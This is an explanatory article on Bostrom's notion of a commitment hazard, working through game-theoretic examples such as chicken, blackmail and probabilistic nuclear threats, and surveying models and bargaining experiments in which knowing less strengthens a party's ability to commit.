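# Commitment hazard: when acquiring information weakens the ability to commit

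## What Bostrom means by a commitment hazard

A commitment hazard is the risk that gaining some information will weaken a party's ability to commit credibly to a course of action. The information is true, and the party would usually be glad to have it, but here it does harm because an opponent stops believing that the party will stick to its course. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this risk in *Information Hazards* (2011), where it is one of about thirty he catalogues.

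Every entry in the catalogue is a kind of information hazard, which is a risk of harm from the spread, or possible spread, of true information. Bostrom leaves out false information because the harm it can do is obvious enough, as when someone believes that a carcinogenic drug is safe. He classifies the hazards in two ways. The first is by the form the information takes, so the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon is a different kind of hazard from the bare idea that fission could make a bomb. The second is by the harm that follows, and this classification includes commitment hazard.

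Bostrom's paper is a catalogue of information hazards. He says he will not try to settle how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. In a footnote about the used car market, he adds that he wants to illuminate "some features of the conceptual landscape", not give a detailed account of any empirical phenomenon. He also thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist. So the entry for commitment hazard is not evidence that the problem is common, or a recommendation of ignorance.

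A hazard to one party may also be a good thing overall. Bostrom's example is a criminal whose whereabouts the police might discover. This is an information hazard for the criminal, though the arrest may be entirely right. The same is true of commitment hazards. If an extortionist learns something that makes his threats less believable, he is worse off but his victims benefit.

### Its place among the adversarial risks

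Bostrom files commitment hazard under adversarial risks, the harms that arise between parties in conflict or competition. Two neighbouring entries help explain it. An enemy hazard is the risk that an enemy or potential enemy will gain information that makes him stronger and so more dangerous, as when a burglar learns where the money is and when the owners will be home. A competitiveness hazard is the risk that a competitor will gain information and so weaken one's own position. It requires no ill will, as when a job applicant loses to a rival who knew more.

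In both of those cases the trouble starts with what the other side learns, but Bostrom introduces commitment hazard as starting with "an agent's own possession of some information". He then says that commitment hazards are sometimes enemy hazards and sometimes competitiveness hazards. This is puzzling if the definitions are taken literally, because it is unclear how my learning something can be a case of my enemy learning something.

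Probably both the party and its opponent learn something. A party's new knowledge damages its commitments only when the opponent knows or suspects that the party has it, and by then the opponent has also learned something useful. The result is also an enemy hazard if the opponent means harm, or a competitiveness hazard if he is only competing. Bostrom's summary table instead lists both enemy hazard and commitment hazard as subtypes of competitiveness hazard. *Types of information hazards*, a list of his definitions on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the same classification. The sentence in Bostrom's text is the better guide because it allows for opponents who intend harm.

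Another related hazard, the knowing-too-much hazard, also begins with a party's own knowledge. Bostrom gives the example of the people who found the body of Stalin's second wife and knew that she had not died of appendicitis, the official cause of death. Their knowledge turned Stalin against them. In a commitment hazard, the party already has an adversary and loses a means of influencing him.

### Commitment and credibility

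A commitment is an act that binds a party in advance to a course of action, or removes the option of departing from it. A party can gain by giving up options it could simply have ignored, because other people base their actions on what they expect it to do. An army that has burned the bridges behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who knows this may decide against attacking. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling built much of his theory of bargaining on sacrifices of this kind.

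As Collins explains in *Strategic moves and commitment*, a chapter of teaching notes on behavioural economics, a commitment works only if the other side can observe it and the party making it cannot reverse it. Anyone could pretend to have made a commitment that the other side cannot observe. A party that can reverse its commitment is as free as before, and the other side will treat it that way.

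Unlike plain commitments, threats and promises are conditional on what the other side does. They influence the other side only if they are credible, meaning that the other side has reason to believe the party making them will carry them out. Collins gives an example of a threat that fails. A customer threatens to complain if a company provides bad service. Once the service has been bad, the customer's payoff is -1 for complaining and 1 for keeping quiet, so the customer will keep quiet. The company can predict this, and it earns 2 from bad service and 1 from good, so it provides bad service whether or not it has heard the threat.

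The credibility of a commitment therefore depends on whether the other side expects the party to find it worthwhile to follow through when the time comes. What the party finds worthwhile depends partly on what it knows by then, so acquiring information can make the commitment less credible.

### The blindfolded driver

Bostrom's main example is the game of chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who could credibly commit to holding his course would win, because his opponent would rather lose the game than crash. Bostrom imagines a game theorist who has himself blindfolded before the start. Because he cannot see how far apart the cars are, he cannot reliably swerve at the last possible moment. His opponent realizes this and swerves.

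It is easier to judge whether the trick works with numbers. Martin uses the following payoffs in *Notes on Nash Equilibrium*, a set of university lecture notes. The first number in each cell is the theorist's payoff and the second is the rival's.

| | Rival swerves | Rival goes straight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Theorist swerves** | 0, 0 | -1, +1 |
| **Theorist goes straight** | +1, -1 | -10, -10 |

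The -10 for a crash is arbitrary, as Martin says; minus infinity might be more reasonable. The structure of the game depends only on crashing being worse than losing.

Suppose a theorist who can see is driving toward a rival who, as in Collins's version of the story, has pulled out his own steering wheel and thrown it from the window. The theorist gets -10 if he goes straight and -1 if he swerves, so he swerves and the rival gets +1. Announcing beforehand that he would never give way would not help. When the moment arrives, he would still lose 10 by keeping his word and only 1 by breaking it, and the rival knows this. The announcement is no more credible than the customer's threat to complain. The theorist's good eyesight is part of the reason he loses, since the rival can rely on him to notice the danger in time and swerve.

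The blindfolded theorist can still steer whenever he likes. He has lost only the ability to make his choice depend on what the rival does. Suppose first that the rival must also choose a course without seeing what the theorist will do. The two then move simultaneously in the game-theoretic sense, because each chooses without knowing the other's choice, even if they don't act at the same instant.

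This simultaneous game has three Nash equilibria, that is, pairs of strategies from which neither driver would gain by departing alone. In one the theorist goes straight and the rival swerves. In another the rival goes straight and the theorist swerves. In the third, both leave the matter to chance. To find the right odds, let *r* be the probability that the rival goes straight. The theorist's expected payoffs are then

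- from going straight: (1 - *r*) × 1 + *r* × (-10) = 1 - 11*r*
- from swerving: (1 - *r*) × 0 + *r* × (-1) = -*r*

The two are equal when *r* = 0.1. By symmetry the same holds for the rival, so in this equilibrium each driver goes straight 10% of the time and swerves 90% of the time. Both swerve in 81% of games, each driver wins in 9%, and they crash in the remaining 1%. Each expects a payoff of -0.1.

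The blindfold saves the theorist from certain defeat by a rival who counts on him to react. With it on, he may win, lose or draw. In one equilibrium he still loses, with a payoff of -1, because he expects the rival to hold course and so turns early. The blindfold also adds the risk of a crash, which a sighted driver who reacts sensibly always avoids. The blindfolded theorist will crash if he and the rival both go straight, each believing the other will yield.

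To win, the theorist needs the rival to expect him to go straight, but the rival does not have to be sure of it. By the calculation above, the rival should swerve if he thinks the chance of the theorist going straight is more than 10%. If the loss from a crash is *C* instead of 10, the threshold is 1/*C*, so when a crash would be terrible, even a slight suspicion is enough. A blindfold might well arouse that suspicion, because people may think that a man who blinds himself at the wheel does not intend to turn it. But the theorist should also swerve if he thinks the chance of the rival going straight is more than 10%. Bostrom says that the blindfold will convince a "hopefully rational" opponent, but rationality is not enough, since a perfectly rational opponent may go straight if he expects the blindfolded driver to lose his nerve.

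Bostrom's conclusion follows more easily if the rival can see and can wait to decide until it is too late for the blindfolded theorist to turn. This reverses the order of play, because the theorist has in effect moved first. The rival sees the theorist's car still on course and swerves. Bostrom may have had this version in mind. If so, the theorist's advantage depends as much on the rival's eyesight as on the blindfold. If the rival also wore a blindfold, the game would again be simultaneous, with its three equilibria.

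Either way, the rival has to know about the blindfold. A blindfold meets the condition that a commitment be observable, but it is hardly irreversible, because the theorist can pull it down in a second. If it slips during the drive, seeing the distance between the cars harms the theorist only if the rival knows he can see it. If the rival notices the slip, he can again count on the theorist to save them both, which is the harm Bostrom defines. If the rival does not notice, the theorist is better off than before, because the rival still expects him to drive on blindly and the theorist can now avoid a crash.

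### Does blackmail fit the definition?

Just before the game of chicken, Bostrom gives another example, blackmail. A blackmailer can succeed only if his target believes that he has incriminating or embarrassing information he could release, so learning of the threat gives him power over her.

Here too someone is worse off for knowing something, but it is less clear that she has lost any power to commit. Before she heard the news, she had made no commitment and was not trying to convince anyone of anything. She can still try to bind herself never to pay, and she now has a reason to for the first time. She could publish the secret herself, which would leave the blackmailer with nothing to sell. *Explanation of Game of Chicken by comparing it to Prisoners Dilemma*, a post on the Alignment Forum, treats blackmail as a game of chicken. On that view, the target's discovery brings her into the game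 by making it possible to threaten her, which is a separate matter from how well she can commit once she is in it.

One can stretch the example to fit. A target who cannot hear a demand cannot give in to it, so in a sense she is bound not to pay, just as a driver without a steering wheel is bound not to turn. If the blackmailer knows she cannot hear him, he has no reason to threaten her. Schelling observed that a bargainer may gain from being unavailable for messages if the other side knows it. On this reading, the news destroys a kind of commitment that she never chose to make.

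The theorist decides for himself whether to wear the blindfold, but the blackmailer's target is protected by her ignorance only while he can't get a letter to her. The blackmail example seems best read as an illustration of the broader point with which Bostrom introduces it, that a person's own knowledge can make her less able to prevail. The blindfold example does match his definition, as does the case of nuclear threats, which he discusses next.

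The repeated prisoner's dilemma fits the idea of a commitment hazard better than blackmail does, though Bostrom classifies it elsewhere. In a single round, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Players who meet repeatedly may still cooperate to secure the other's cooperation in later rounds. If they learn how many rounds there will be, this cooperation can break down. Both have an incentive to betray in the last round, since there is no future cooperation to protect. Foreseeing this, they have the same incentive in the round before, and so on back to the first. A promise to cooperate to the end was believable while neither knew when the end would come. Bostrom calls this an unveiling hazard, a harm to arrangements that depend on shared ignorance, and lists it among the risks to social organisation and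 markets. It is also a case of information weakening the ability to commit, though here both players lose by it.

### The single agent who never appears

Bostrom says in a parenthesis after the definition that commitment hazards can also arise for a single agent, "as we shall see later", but he never returns to the subject under that name. The same words appear in the 2009 draft of *Information Hazards*, so the promise was not a late addition that he forgot to follow up.

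Two later passages come close to describing a commitment hazard, and the closer one is about temptation. People resist temptation partly by putting its object out of their minds, and Bostrom points out that information can undermine this effort, as when a vivid account of a fine wine's qualities may harm a recovering alcoholic. One can describe this as a commitment hazard with the same person on both sides. A drinker who resolves on Monday to abstain needs to count on himself to still abstain on Friday, and what he reads on Thursday makes that harder to count on. The fit is imperfect because the information weakens his resolve directly, whether or not anyone knows he has read it, while the driver whose blindfold slips is harmed only through what his rival believes.

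The other passage concerns people who expect to be temporarily swayed by dangerous illusions and impulses. Bostrom advises them to have themselves "tied to the mast" first. The image comes from the *Odyssey*, where the sailors row past the Sirens with wax in their ears and Odysseus, who wants to hear the song, has the crew bind him to the mast. The wax keeps out information that would lead the men off course, as the blindfold is meant to. The rope, like the missing steering wheel, holds Odysseus to his commitment whatever he hears.

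## When game theory says that knowing less helps

Odysseus's rope and the driver's missing steering wheel are ways of binding oneself. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that bargaining power is often the ability to bind oneself, and that intelligence, money and physical strength can be disadvantages. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea as a graduate student and then saw it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

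In one of his examples, a man is buying a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows this, so he has no reason to believe the buyer who says he will pay no more than $16,000. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see that the buyer really will refuse to pay more, and sells for $16,000 unless he holds back out of spite. However, the seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party collects nothing. This is harder to do if the buyer has bet with many people at once.

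What each side knows matters when both can bind themselves. Schelling imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer final. The first to make such an offer wins, since the other can only take it or leave it. If the two bargain by letter, each may sign before the other's letter arrives, binding them to incompatible prices and preventing a sale. A bargainer who receives the other's letter in time has to give way or lose the deal. One who cannot receive letters won't give way in response to one, and if the other side knows this, it has to hold back.

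In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling finds the same advantage in everyday life. If a motorist sees a policeman's signal and ignores it, the policeman has to give him a ticket. If the motorist avoids looking, the policeman may think he is merely stupid and stay at his post. Soldiers facing a riot should avoid eye contact, so that the crowd can see that its threats are not getting through. If the crowd doesn't realize this, it may make a threat that goes unheard and then have to carry it out, which hurts both sides.

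Schelling's general condition is that genuine ignorance can help a player "if it is recognized and taken into account by an opponent". This is observed ignorance, meaning that the other side knows what the player does not know. *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2011) gives the example of two people about to collide on a crowded street. The one who notices steps aside, and the distracted one keeps to his path. A pedestrian who pretends to be distracted gets the same benefit if he fools the other. But Schelling points out that it is easier to convince people of something true than of something false, which is a reason to prefer real ignorance.

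The distracted pedestrian benefits because neither person wants a collision. Schelling says that ignorance has no such advantage in a zero-sum game. One player's gain is always the other's loss in these games, so the informed player has no shared disaster to prevent.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

Some threats work only while neither side knows how a crisis would end. Suppose country A wants a concession that would make country B lose 10, and each would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. A's threat to start a nuclear war is not credible, since A would lose 1,000 over a concession worth much less. But A can threaten to take a step that might lead to one, such as starting a conventional skirmish or putting its nuclear forces on high alert. Bostrom discusses this probabilistic threat, which Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance".

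If the crisis carries a 2% risk of war, B's expected loss from refusing A's demand is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. B would lose only 10 by conceding, so it concedes if it expects A to go ahead. A's expected loss from going ahead is also 20, compared with 1,000 for starting a war. The threat is not automatically credible, because A still loses by carrying it out, but A might accept that loss to protect its reputation. If A values its reputation for carrying out threats at 50, it will start a crisis but not a war.

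With these figures, the threat works for any risk between 1% and 5%. Below 1%, B would rather accept the risk than concede. Above 5%, A would rather lose its reputation than start the crisis. Schelling complained that people think a trip wire (a small force whose destruction would draw its country into war) either works or doesn't, when there is a range of probabilities in between.

Now suppose both countries learn for certain how the key people would react in a crisis. If they learn that it would escalate, A would lose 1,000 by starting one, so B can be confident that A will not. If they learn that it would not escalate, B would lose nothing in a crisis and has no reason to concede. Either way, A's threat no longer works. Less decisive news may leave the threat intact. If the estimated risk rises from 2% to 3%, for example, B still concedes.

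New information also can't undermine the threat if the risk comes from something nobody can find out in advance, such as a radar fault. Bostrom is concerned instead with uncertainty about how people would behave, which a spy or a leaked document could remove. He suggests that such considerations may have led the superpowers to keep their strategic postures somewhat ambiguous during the Cold War.

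In a footnote he argues that A can lose its threat even if B learns nothing about how the crisis would end. Suppose A knows what it would do in a crisis. B does not know what A would do, but knows that A knows and that A cannot be sure B will yield. B can then reason that if A knew it would launch its missiles, it would be unlikely to risk threatening a crisis. When A does make the threat, B can infer that A probably knows the crisis would stay below nuclear war, so B is less likely to yield.

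The argument is even stronger with the figures above. An A that knew it would launch might still bluff, but if B refused, A would back down and lose 50 in reputation rather than go ahead and lose 1,000. A would knowingly start only harmless crises, so B can refuse safely.

If B believes that A knows whether the crisis would lead to war, B refuses for the same reason, even if A doesn't know. A may then start the crisis to protect its reputation, with a 2% risk of war that B thought it had ruled out. If A does know that the crisis would be harmless, but B doesn't suspect that A knows, the threat works as well as before and A can carry it out without risking war.

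### Why free information never hurts a lone decision-maker

Free information never lowers the expected payoff of a rational person deciding alone, because she can always act as if she had not learned it. The statistician I. J. Good proved this result in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967).

Let *u*(*a*, *s*) be her payoff if she takes action *a* and the state of the world is *s*, and let *x* be what she could learn before acting. Then

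E[ max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *x*] ] ≥ max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*)].

The right side is her expected payoff if she picks one action without looking. The left side is her expected payoff if she looks first and then picks the best action given what she has learned. After looking, she can still pick the action she would have chosen without looking, so the left side cannot be smaller.

The proof assumes that looking does not change the probabilities of the states. The weather, for example, will be the same whether or not she reads the forecast. In a game, though, the state includes what other people do, and they may behave differently if they know that she will look. Whitmeyer (2020) makes the same distinction in *Bayesian Elicitation*. A decision-maker never does worse by seeing a message from nature clearly, but if another person chooses the message, how much she can see may affect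 what he sends.

If the others do not know she has looked, their behaviour stays the same and Good's result applies again. This is why knowledge that B never suspected did not hurt A.

### The employer who learns too much

In *Arm's Length Relationships* (1995), the economist Jacques Crémer showed that an employer who cannot commit herself in advance may do better not to find out why a worker failed, because knowing the reason makes it harder to carry out a threat of dismissal.

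Half of all workers are able. An able worker succeeds 90% of the time if he works hard and 50% of the time if he does not. The others always fail. A success brings the employer 10 this year. Next year an able worker will be worth 10 to her and any other worker will be worth nothing, so a new recruit is worth 5 on average. Keeping the job is worth 10 to the worker, and working hard costs him 2.

Suppose first that the employer sees only results. If able workers work hard, a worker who fails has only a 1 in 11 chance of being able, so he is worth about 0.9 next year. A new recruit is worth 5, so she replaces him out of self-interest. An able worker who foresees this works hard, because doing so gives him a 90% chance of keeping the job, which is worth 9 - 2 = 7 after subtracting 2 for the effort. If he doesn't work hard, his chance is 50%, which is worth only 5.

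Now suppose she investigates each failure and learns whether the worker is able. An able worker who failed is still worth 10 next year, so dismissing him would cost her 5. She keeps him whether he was unlucky or lazy. He knows this beforehand, so he does not work hard. She can threaten to dismiss him anyway, but he has no reason to believe her.

| | Employer's payoff this year | Next year | Total |
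| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Sees only results** | 4.5 | 7.25 | 11.75 |
| **Also learns who is able** | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 |

The investigation does improve her choice of whom to keep, which is worth 0.25. But it costs her 2 in lost effort.

Ignorance works as a commitment for her only if she can commit to staying ignorant, and a promise not to investigate is not enough. Once a worker has failed, nothing she learns can change the effort he made. She is then in the position of Good's lone decision-maker, and investigating can only help her. In this example, it is worth about 0.45 to her each time a worker fails. The worker can work this out too, so he will believe that she will stay ignorant only if investigating has a downside for her that outweighs this gain. Keeping workers at arm's length is one way to create such a downside.

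### When a power to commit removes the harm

If the employer could bind herself to dismiss everyone who failed, she could investigate as much as she liked. Whitmeyer examines when this is true more generally, in games where one person who knows the facts sends a message and another sees it and acts.

In his main example, a chief operating officer is deciding whether to close a branch that has a 2/3 chance of being viable. She gets 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one. The branch manager knows whether the branch is viable. He prefers to invest in new equipment only if it is, but he cares more about keeping the branch open. If the officer could take his investment as proof of viability, the manager of a failing branch would invest too. So in equilibrium the manager makes the same choice whether or not the branch is viable, and the officer learns nothing from watching him. She keeps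 the branch open and is right 2/3 of the time.

The officer does better if she stops watching and relies on a middle manager, who reports "fine" whenever the branch manager invests. When the branch manager does not invest, the middle manager is equally likely to report "fine" or "bad". This gives the manager of a failing branch an even chance of keeping it open without a wasteful investment, which is just enough to make him willing not to invest. The officer closes the branch when she hears "bad", and is right 5/6 of the time.

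She could achieve the same result by watching him directly and committing to close the branch only half the time if he does not invest. Without that commitment, she would close it every time, because she would know that a branch without investment was failing.

Whitmeyer proves that if the person acting has only two options, and cares about the message only for what it tells her, choosing how much to see is as good as being able to commit to any rule. Free public information before such a game never hurts her if she has that choice, but it can if she doesn't control what she sees.

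With three options, the decision-maker's control over what she sees may not be enough to remove the harm. In one of Whitmeyer's examples, she can expect a payoff of about 1.288 without any advance information and about 1.279 with it. If she could commit to a rule for responding to messages, she would get about 1.385 in either case. Whitmeyer proves that full commitment always removes the harm in these games. The sender already knows the facts, so public news does not change his incentives unless it changes how she will respond. If she can commit, she can keep the rule she would have used without the news.

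Ignorance cannot make every threat credible. Whitmeyer describes a firm that benefits from its workers' education but would want to hire any applicant. It would like to threaten to reject those with too little education, so that they study more. But rejecting an applicant would be a loss whatever the firm knows about him, so only a real power to commit would make the threat credible. The same is true of the customer who threatens to complain about bad service. Ignorance could help Crémer's employer only because dismissing a failed worker was her best choice as long as she did not know which workers were able.

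### How much knowledge is too much

The harm may begin only after a player has acquired some information. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (Young and Belmonte, 2020) studies "oracle games", in which one player can pay for a chance to learn the other's move. In one of these games, each player picks one of two options. If the picks match, the first player gets 4 and the second loses 1. If they differ, the first gets 0 and the second gets 2. The second player can also opt out, which leaves both with 0.

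Without an oracle, both choose at random, and the first player expects 2 while the second expects 0.5. Suppose the first player has a probability *I* of learning the second's choice in time to match it. As long as the second keeps playing, their expected payoffs, before the cost of the oracle, are

- for the first player: 2 + 2*I*
- for the second player: 0.5 - 1.5*I*

Information therefore helps the first player up to *I* = 1/3, where the second player's expected payoff from playing is zero. If the first player were certain to learn the choice, the second would always opt out and both would get 0. The same problem appears when the first player decides how much to pay. As the oracle gets cheaper, the second player opts out more often, until the first would be better off if the oracle did not exist. The first player might like to promise to ignore what the oracle reveals, but as Young and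 Belmonte say, the information cannot be "unseen".

In *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026), the harm comes from knowing what one is proposing. A proposer picks one of several policies and a responder accepts or rejects it. The main example has eight policies, drawn at random. Each gives the proposer some amount *x* and the responder 2 - *x*, where *x* is 1 on average but can be much larger. Only the proposer knows what all the policies are worth. The responder has a 25% chance of being able to judge the proposed policy, and otherwise has to decide blindly.

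A responder who cannot judge the proposal worries that the proposer has picked one that is good for him and bad for her. He proposes something good for both in about 84% of cases, but she accepts blindly only about 17% of the time. His expected payoff is 0.58 and hers is 0.10. If he could commit to learning nothing about the policies, he would have to choose one at random, and she would be willing to accept it without being able to judge it. His expected payoff would rise to 0.90 and hers to 1.03.

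He would do better than by staying uninformed if he could see the policies and commit to proposing only those that benefit both, in which case he would expect 1.47. Ali and colleagues also show that staying uninformed helps him only if the responder is unlikely to be able to judge the policies for herself. If she usually can, she already has enough reason to accept, and he does better by knowing what he is offering.

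### Hiding information from a later self

Good's result also assumes that the person who learns something and the person who later acts on it want the same thing. Someone who expects to give in to temptation may violate this assumption even when acting alone. This is one way to interpret Bostrom's remark that commitment hazards can arise for a single agent. Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti analysed such a case in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (2000), in which a person's preferences change over time and he can learn for free how harmful his consumption is.

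Suppose a smoker gives everything in the future half the weight he gives the present. Smoking on Tuesday would give him 10 units of pleasure that day and cause some harm later. On Monday both are still in the future, so he wants to smoke on Tuesday only if the harm is less than 10. When Tuesday comes, the pleasure is immediate but the harm still counts for half, so he will smoke if the harm is less than 20.

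Suppose the harm is equally likely to be 15 or 45. If he does not find out which, he expects a harm of 30, counts it as 15 on Tuesday, and abstains. If he learns it is 15, he counts it as 7.5 and smokes. On Monday he would rather abstain in either case, so he has reason to refuse the information even though it is free. He would have more reason to want it if the harm might be below 10, because without it he could give up a pleasure he approves of even on Monday.

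By Tuesday, however, he is tempted to look. If the harm is 15 he can smoke, and if it is 45 he has lost nothing. But he may hold back because, if he learns that the harm is only 15, he will also smoke on Wednesday and every day after, which on Tuesday he still does not want. This can outweigh one day's pleasure, but only if he can foresee no last day. On a known last day he would have no future ignorance to protect, and his restraint would unravel from there back to the start, as cooperation does in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Carrillo and Mariotti found equilibria in which the person stops learning before he knows the full truth and is better off at every stage than if he had learned everything.

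## Bargaining experiments on the advantage of not knowing

Refusing free information usually seems foolish, so people might not think of doing it even in a game where it would help them. *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009), a working paper with detailed figures, tested this with 254 participants at the University of Copenhagen. The published article, *Do people make strategic commitments?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2010), reaches the same conclusions.

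### Choosing not to see a demand

The participants played a Nash demand game, in which two players each demand a share of 100 points and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 100. Player A made his demand first, and player B might or might not see it before making hers.

Suppose A knows that B will look. If he demands 99, B gets 1 point by demanding 1 and nothing by demanding more, so she demands 1 if she cares only about money. A can foresee this, so he demands 99 or even 100, and B gets at most 1.

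If A knows that B will not look, the two in effect move simultaneously, and any two demands that add up to 100 are an equilibrium, including 99 for A and 1 for B. Poulsen and Roos assume that the players will settle on 50 each, because an equal split is the obvious one to coordinate on. Even if B is unsure of this, not looking is at least as good for her as looking, provided she expects an equilibrium that gives her 1 point or more.

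If A cannot see whether B has chosen to look, Good's result applies and looking can only help her.

Poulsen and Roos ran four versions of the game. In the first, B decided in advance whether to see A's demand, and A learned her decision before making the demand. In the second, B also decided in advance, but A did not learn her decision. In the third, B decided after A had made his demand. In the fourth, B always saw the demand. Participants kept the same role for 15 rounds, with a randomly chosen partner in each round.

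When A could see B's choice, the share of B players who declined to look rose from under 40% at the start to over 85% by the end, averaging 70.7% over all rounds. The average was 18.2% when B decided before A's demand but A could not see the choice, and 11.2% when B decided after the demand. The difference between these last two conditions faded over the rounds, so deciding early had no lasting effect on B players' choices if A could not see them.

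The table gives the average results in points.

| | A's demand | A earned | B earned | Total earned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A sees that B will not look** | 49.6 | 46.1 | 46.3 | 92.4 |
| **A sees that B will look** | 63.3 | 45.9 | 31.2 | 77.1 |
| **A cannot see B's choice; B does not look** | 59.9 | 23.8 | 21.4 | 45.2 |
| **A cannot see B's choice; B looks** | 59.9 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 80.3 |
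| **B always looks** | 60.2 | 48.9 | 34.6 | 83.5 |

B gained about 15 points a round by not looking when A knew she had not looked. When he did not know, she lost about 12 points a round, because he kept demanding about 60 while she asked for about half. This agrees with Schelling's condition that the opponent must recognise the ignorance. A also did worse when he did not know about B's ignorance, because most of these deals failed.

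In the experiment, A earned about 46 whether or not B looked, although in theory B's gain from not looking comes out of A's share, which falls from 99 to 50. B players who looked were willing to lose money to punish a greedy demand. In the version where B always looked, about 22% of those who saw a demand of 65 asked for more than the remaining 35, which left both players with nothing. When A demanded 80, 70% asked for more than the remaining 20. When A knew that B would not look, A asked for exactly 50 in 343 of 382 cases, and B did so in 337. Most of B's gain therefore came from deals that would otherwise have failed.

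B players chose whether to look, so those who looked may already have been worse bargainers. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since B players who had to look earned only 34.6.

### Learning to look away

*Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen, 2007), an earlier draft of the same study, suggests that participants started with a bias towards thinking that "information is good" and unlearned it when it cost them money. The later analysis supports this. The more a B player had earned on average from not looking, the more likely she was not to look in the next round. B players who had reason to look, because A could not see whether they did, mostly looked from the start.

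Slow learning matters because many real conflicts happen only once. Most B players chose to look in the first round, and a government in a nuclear crisis does not get 15 rounds to learn whether it should have refused a piece of intelligence.

Fifteen rounds may not be enough in a more complicated game. Poulsen and Roos compare their results with an experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2006), in which two firms choose how much to produce and each does best by committing to a quantity early. Many participants waited to see what the other firm would do, and their share fell only slowly.

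B players in the Copenhagen experiment also did not have to make their ignorance credible, because the computer did not let them change their minds once they had decided not to look. Poulsen says he deliberately left out how players achieve such a commitment, what it costs and whether they can renegotiate it. The version in which B decided after A's demand suggests how B players would behave if the computer did not enforce their decision. Almost 89% looked, so a mere promise not to look would have been no more believable than a promise from Crémer's employer not to investigate.

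The stakes were also small. The 100 points were worth about $3.60, so a B player who refused the remaining 35 gave up about $1.26. With more at stake, fewer B players might give up money to punish a greedy demand, and A might demand more from a B player who looked. Not looking would then be worth more to B, and more of her gain would come from A, as the theory predicts. The participants were students playing against strangers. A diplomat who refuses to hear an offer may have to justify this to her government, which could make refusing harder. But she may know the tactic well enough not to need practice rounds.

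### Not knowing which game it is

B players in Copenhagen could avoid seeing an opponent's move, while participants in *Strategic commitment to forgo information* (Kandel, Mugerman and Winter, 2025) could avoid learning which game they were playing. Each pair saw two possible games, and each person chose whether to find out, for free, which one they would play. Before playing, each participant heard whether the other had chosen to find out. One setting used two games in which the players had common interests, another used two in which their interests conflicted, and the third used one of each.

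A simple example, not one of theirs, shows how ignorance can help. Two partners, Ann and Bob, can each work or shirk in one of two equally likely games. Ann gains 2 from working in one game and loses 1 from working in the other. Bob knows which game it is. Ann gains 3 whenever Bob works, but he works only if he expects her to.

If Ann learns which game it is, she works only in the game where working gains her 2. Bob does the same, so she gets 2 + 3 = 5 in that game and 0 in the other, an average of 2.5. If she does not know, she works in both, because working gains her 0.5 on average. If Bob knows she is uninformed, he also works in both. She then gets 5 in one game and -1 + 3 = 2 in the other, an average of 3.5. Ann's ignorance commits her to working in the game where she would otherwise shirk, which benefits her because Bob then works there too.

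Kandel and colleagues found that participants understood that declining information could lead the other player to cooperate more. Their tendency to decline it matched what theory predicts for rational players. The advantage of ignorance that the other player can observe is therefore not limited to the Nash demand game or its obvious equal split.

### Ignorance as an excuse

In an experiment at the University of Cologne with 592 participants, Conrads and Irlenbusch found an advantage of ignorance that may have little to do with commitment. A proposer chose one of two offers, and a responder either accepted it or rejected it, leaving both players with nothing. One offer always paid the proposer more, and chance determined whether it was also better for the responder. If it was not, it gave the proposer €6 and the responder €1, while the other offer gave them nearly equal amounts. The responder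 always knew which case applied, but the proposer's knowledge varied across the five versions of the experiment.

The table shows how many responders were willing to accept the unequal offer of €6 and €1.

| What the responder knew about the proposer | Willing to accept |
| --- | --- |
| The experimenters kept him ignorant | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| The experimenters informed him | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| He was ignorant, perhaps by choice and perhaps because he had tried to find out and failed | 21 of 31 (68%) |
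| He chose to remain ignorant | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| He could find out, but the responder did not know whether he had | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| He chose to find out | 14 of 35 (40%) |
| He tried to find out, with a 50% chance of success, and succeeded | 8 of 20 (40%) |

At these rates, a proposer who made the unequal offer could expect about €5.63 if the experimenters had kept him ignorant and €4.13 if they had informed him. The evidence for this difference is only moderate. If ignorance had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the predicted direction 7.7% of the time (one-sided p = 0.077).

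The evidence that proposers benefit from choosing ignorance is weaker. Responders accepted the unequal offer more often from proposers who had chosen not to know than from those who had chosen to find out, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.326, two-sided). The difference was larger when responders could not tell whether a proposer's ignorance was deliberate (p = 0.082, two-sided). The published version, *Strategic ignorance in ultimatum bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2013), concludes that using ignorance strategically is beneficial if opponents are uncertain about intentions, which the data suggest but do not establish.

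Their explanation is that responders forgive an unequal offer if the proposer did not intend it. One responder wrote that he would reject €1 from a proposer who had found out, but would have accepted any offer from one who had not, because chance would then have decided it. Some proposers counted on this, including one who wrote that he had chosen not to know in order to have an excuse.

The proposer's ignorance works differently from a commitment. The blindfolded driver's rival swerves because he expects the driver to go straight and wants to avoid a crash. In Cologne, the responder moves last and gets €1 by accepting and nothing by refusing, whatever the proposer knew, so he would always accept if he cared only about money. The proposer's ignorance changes only the responder's opinion of the proposer.

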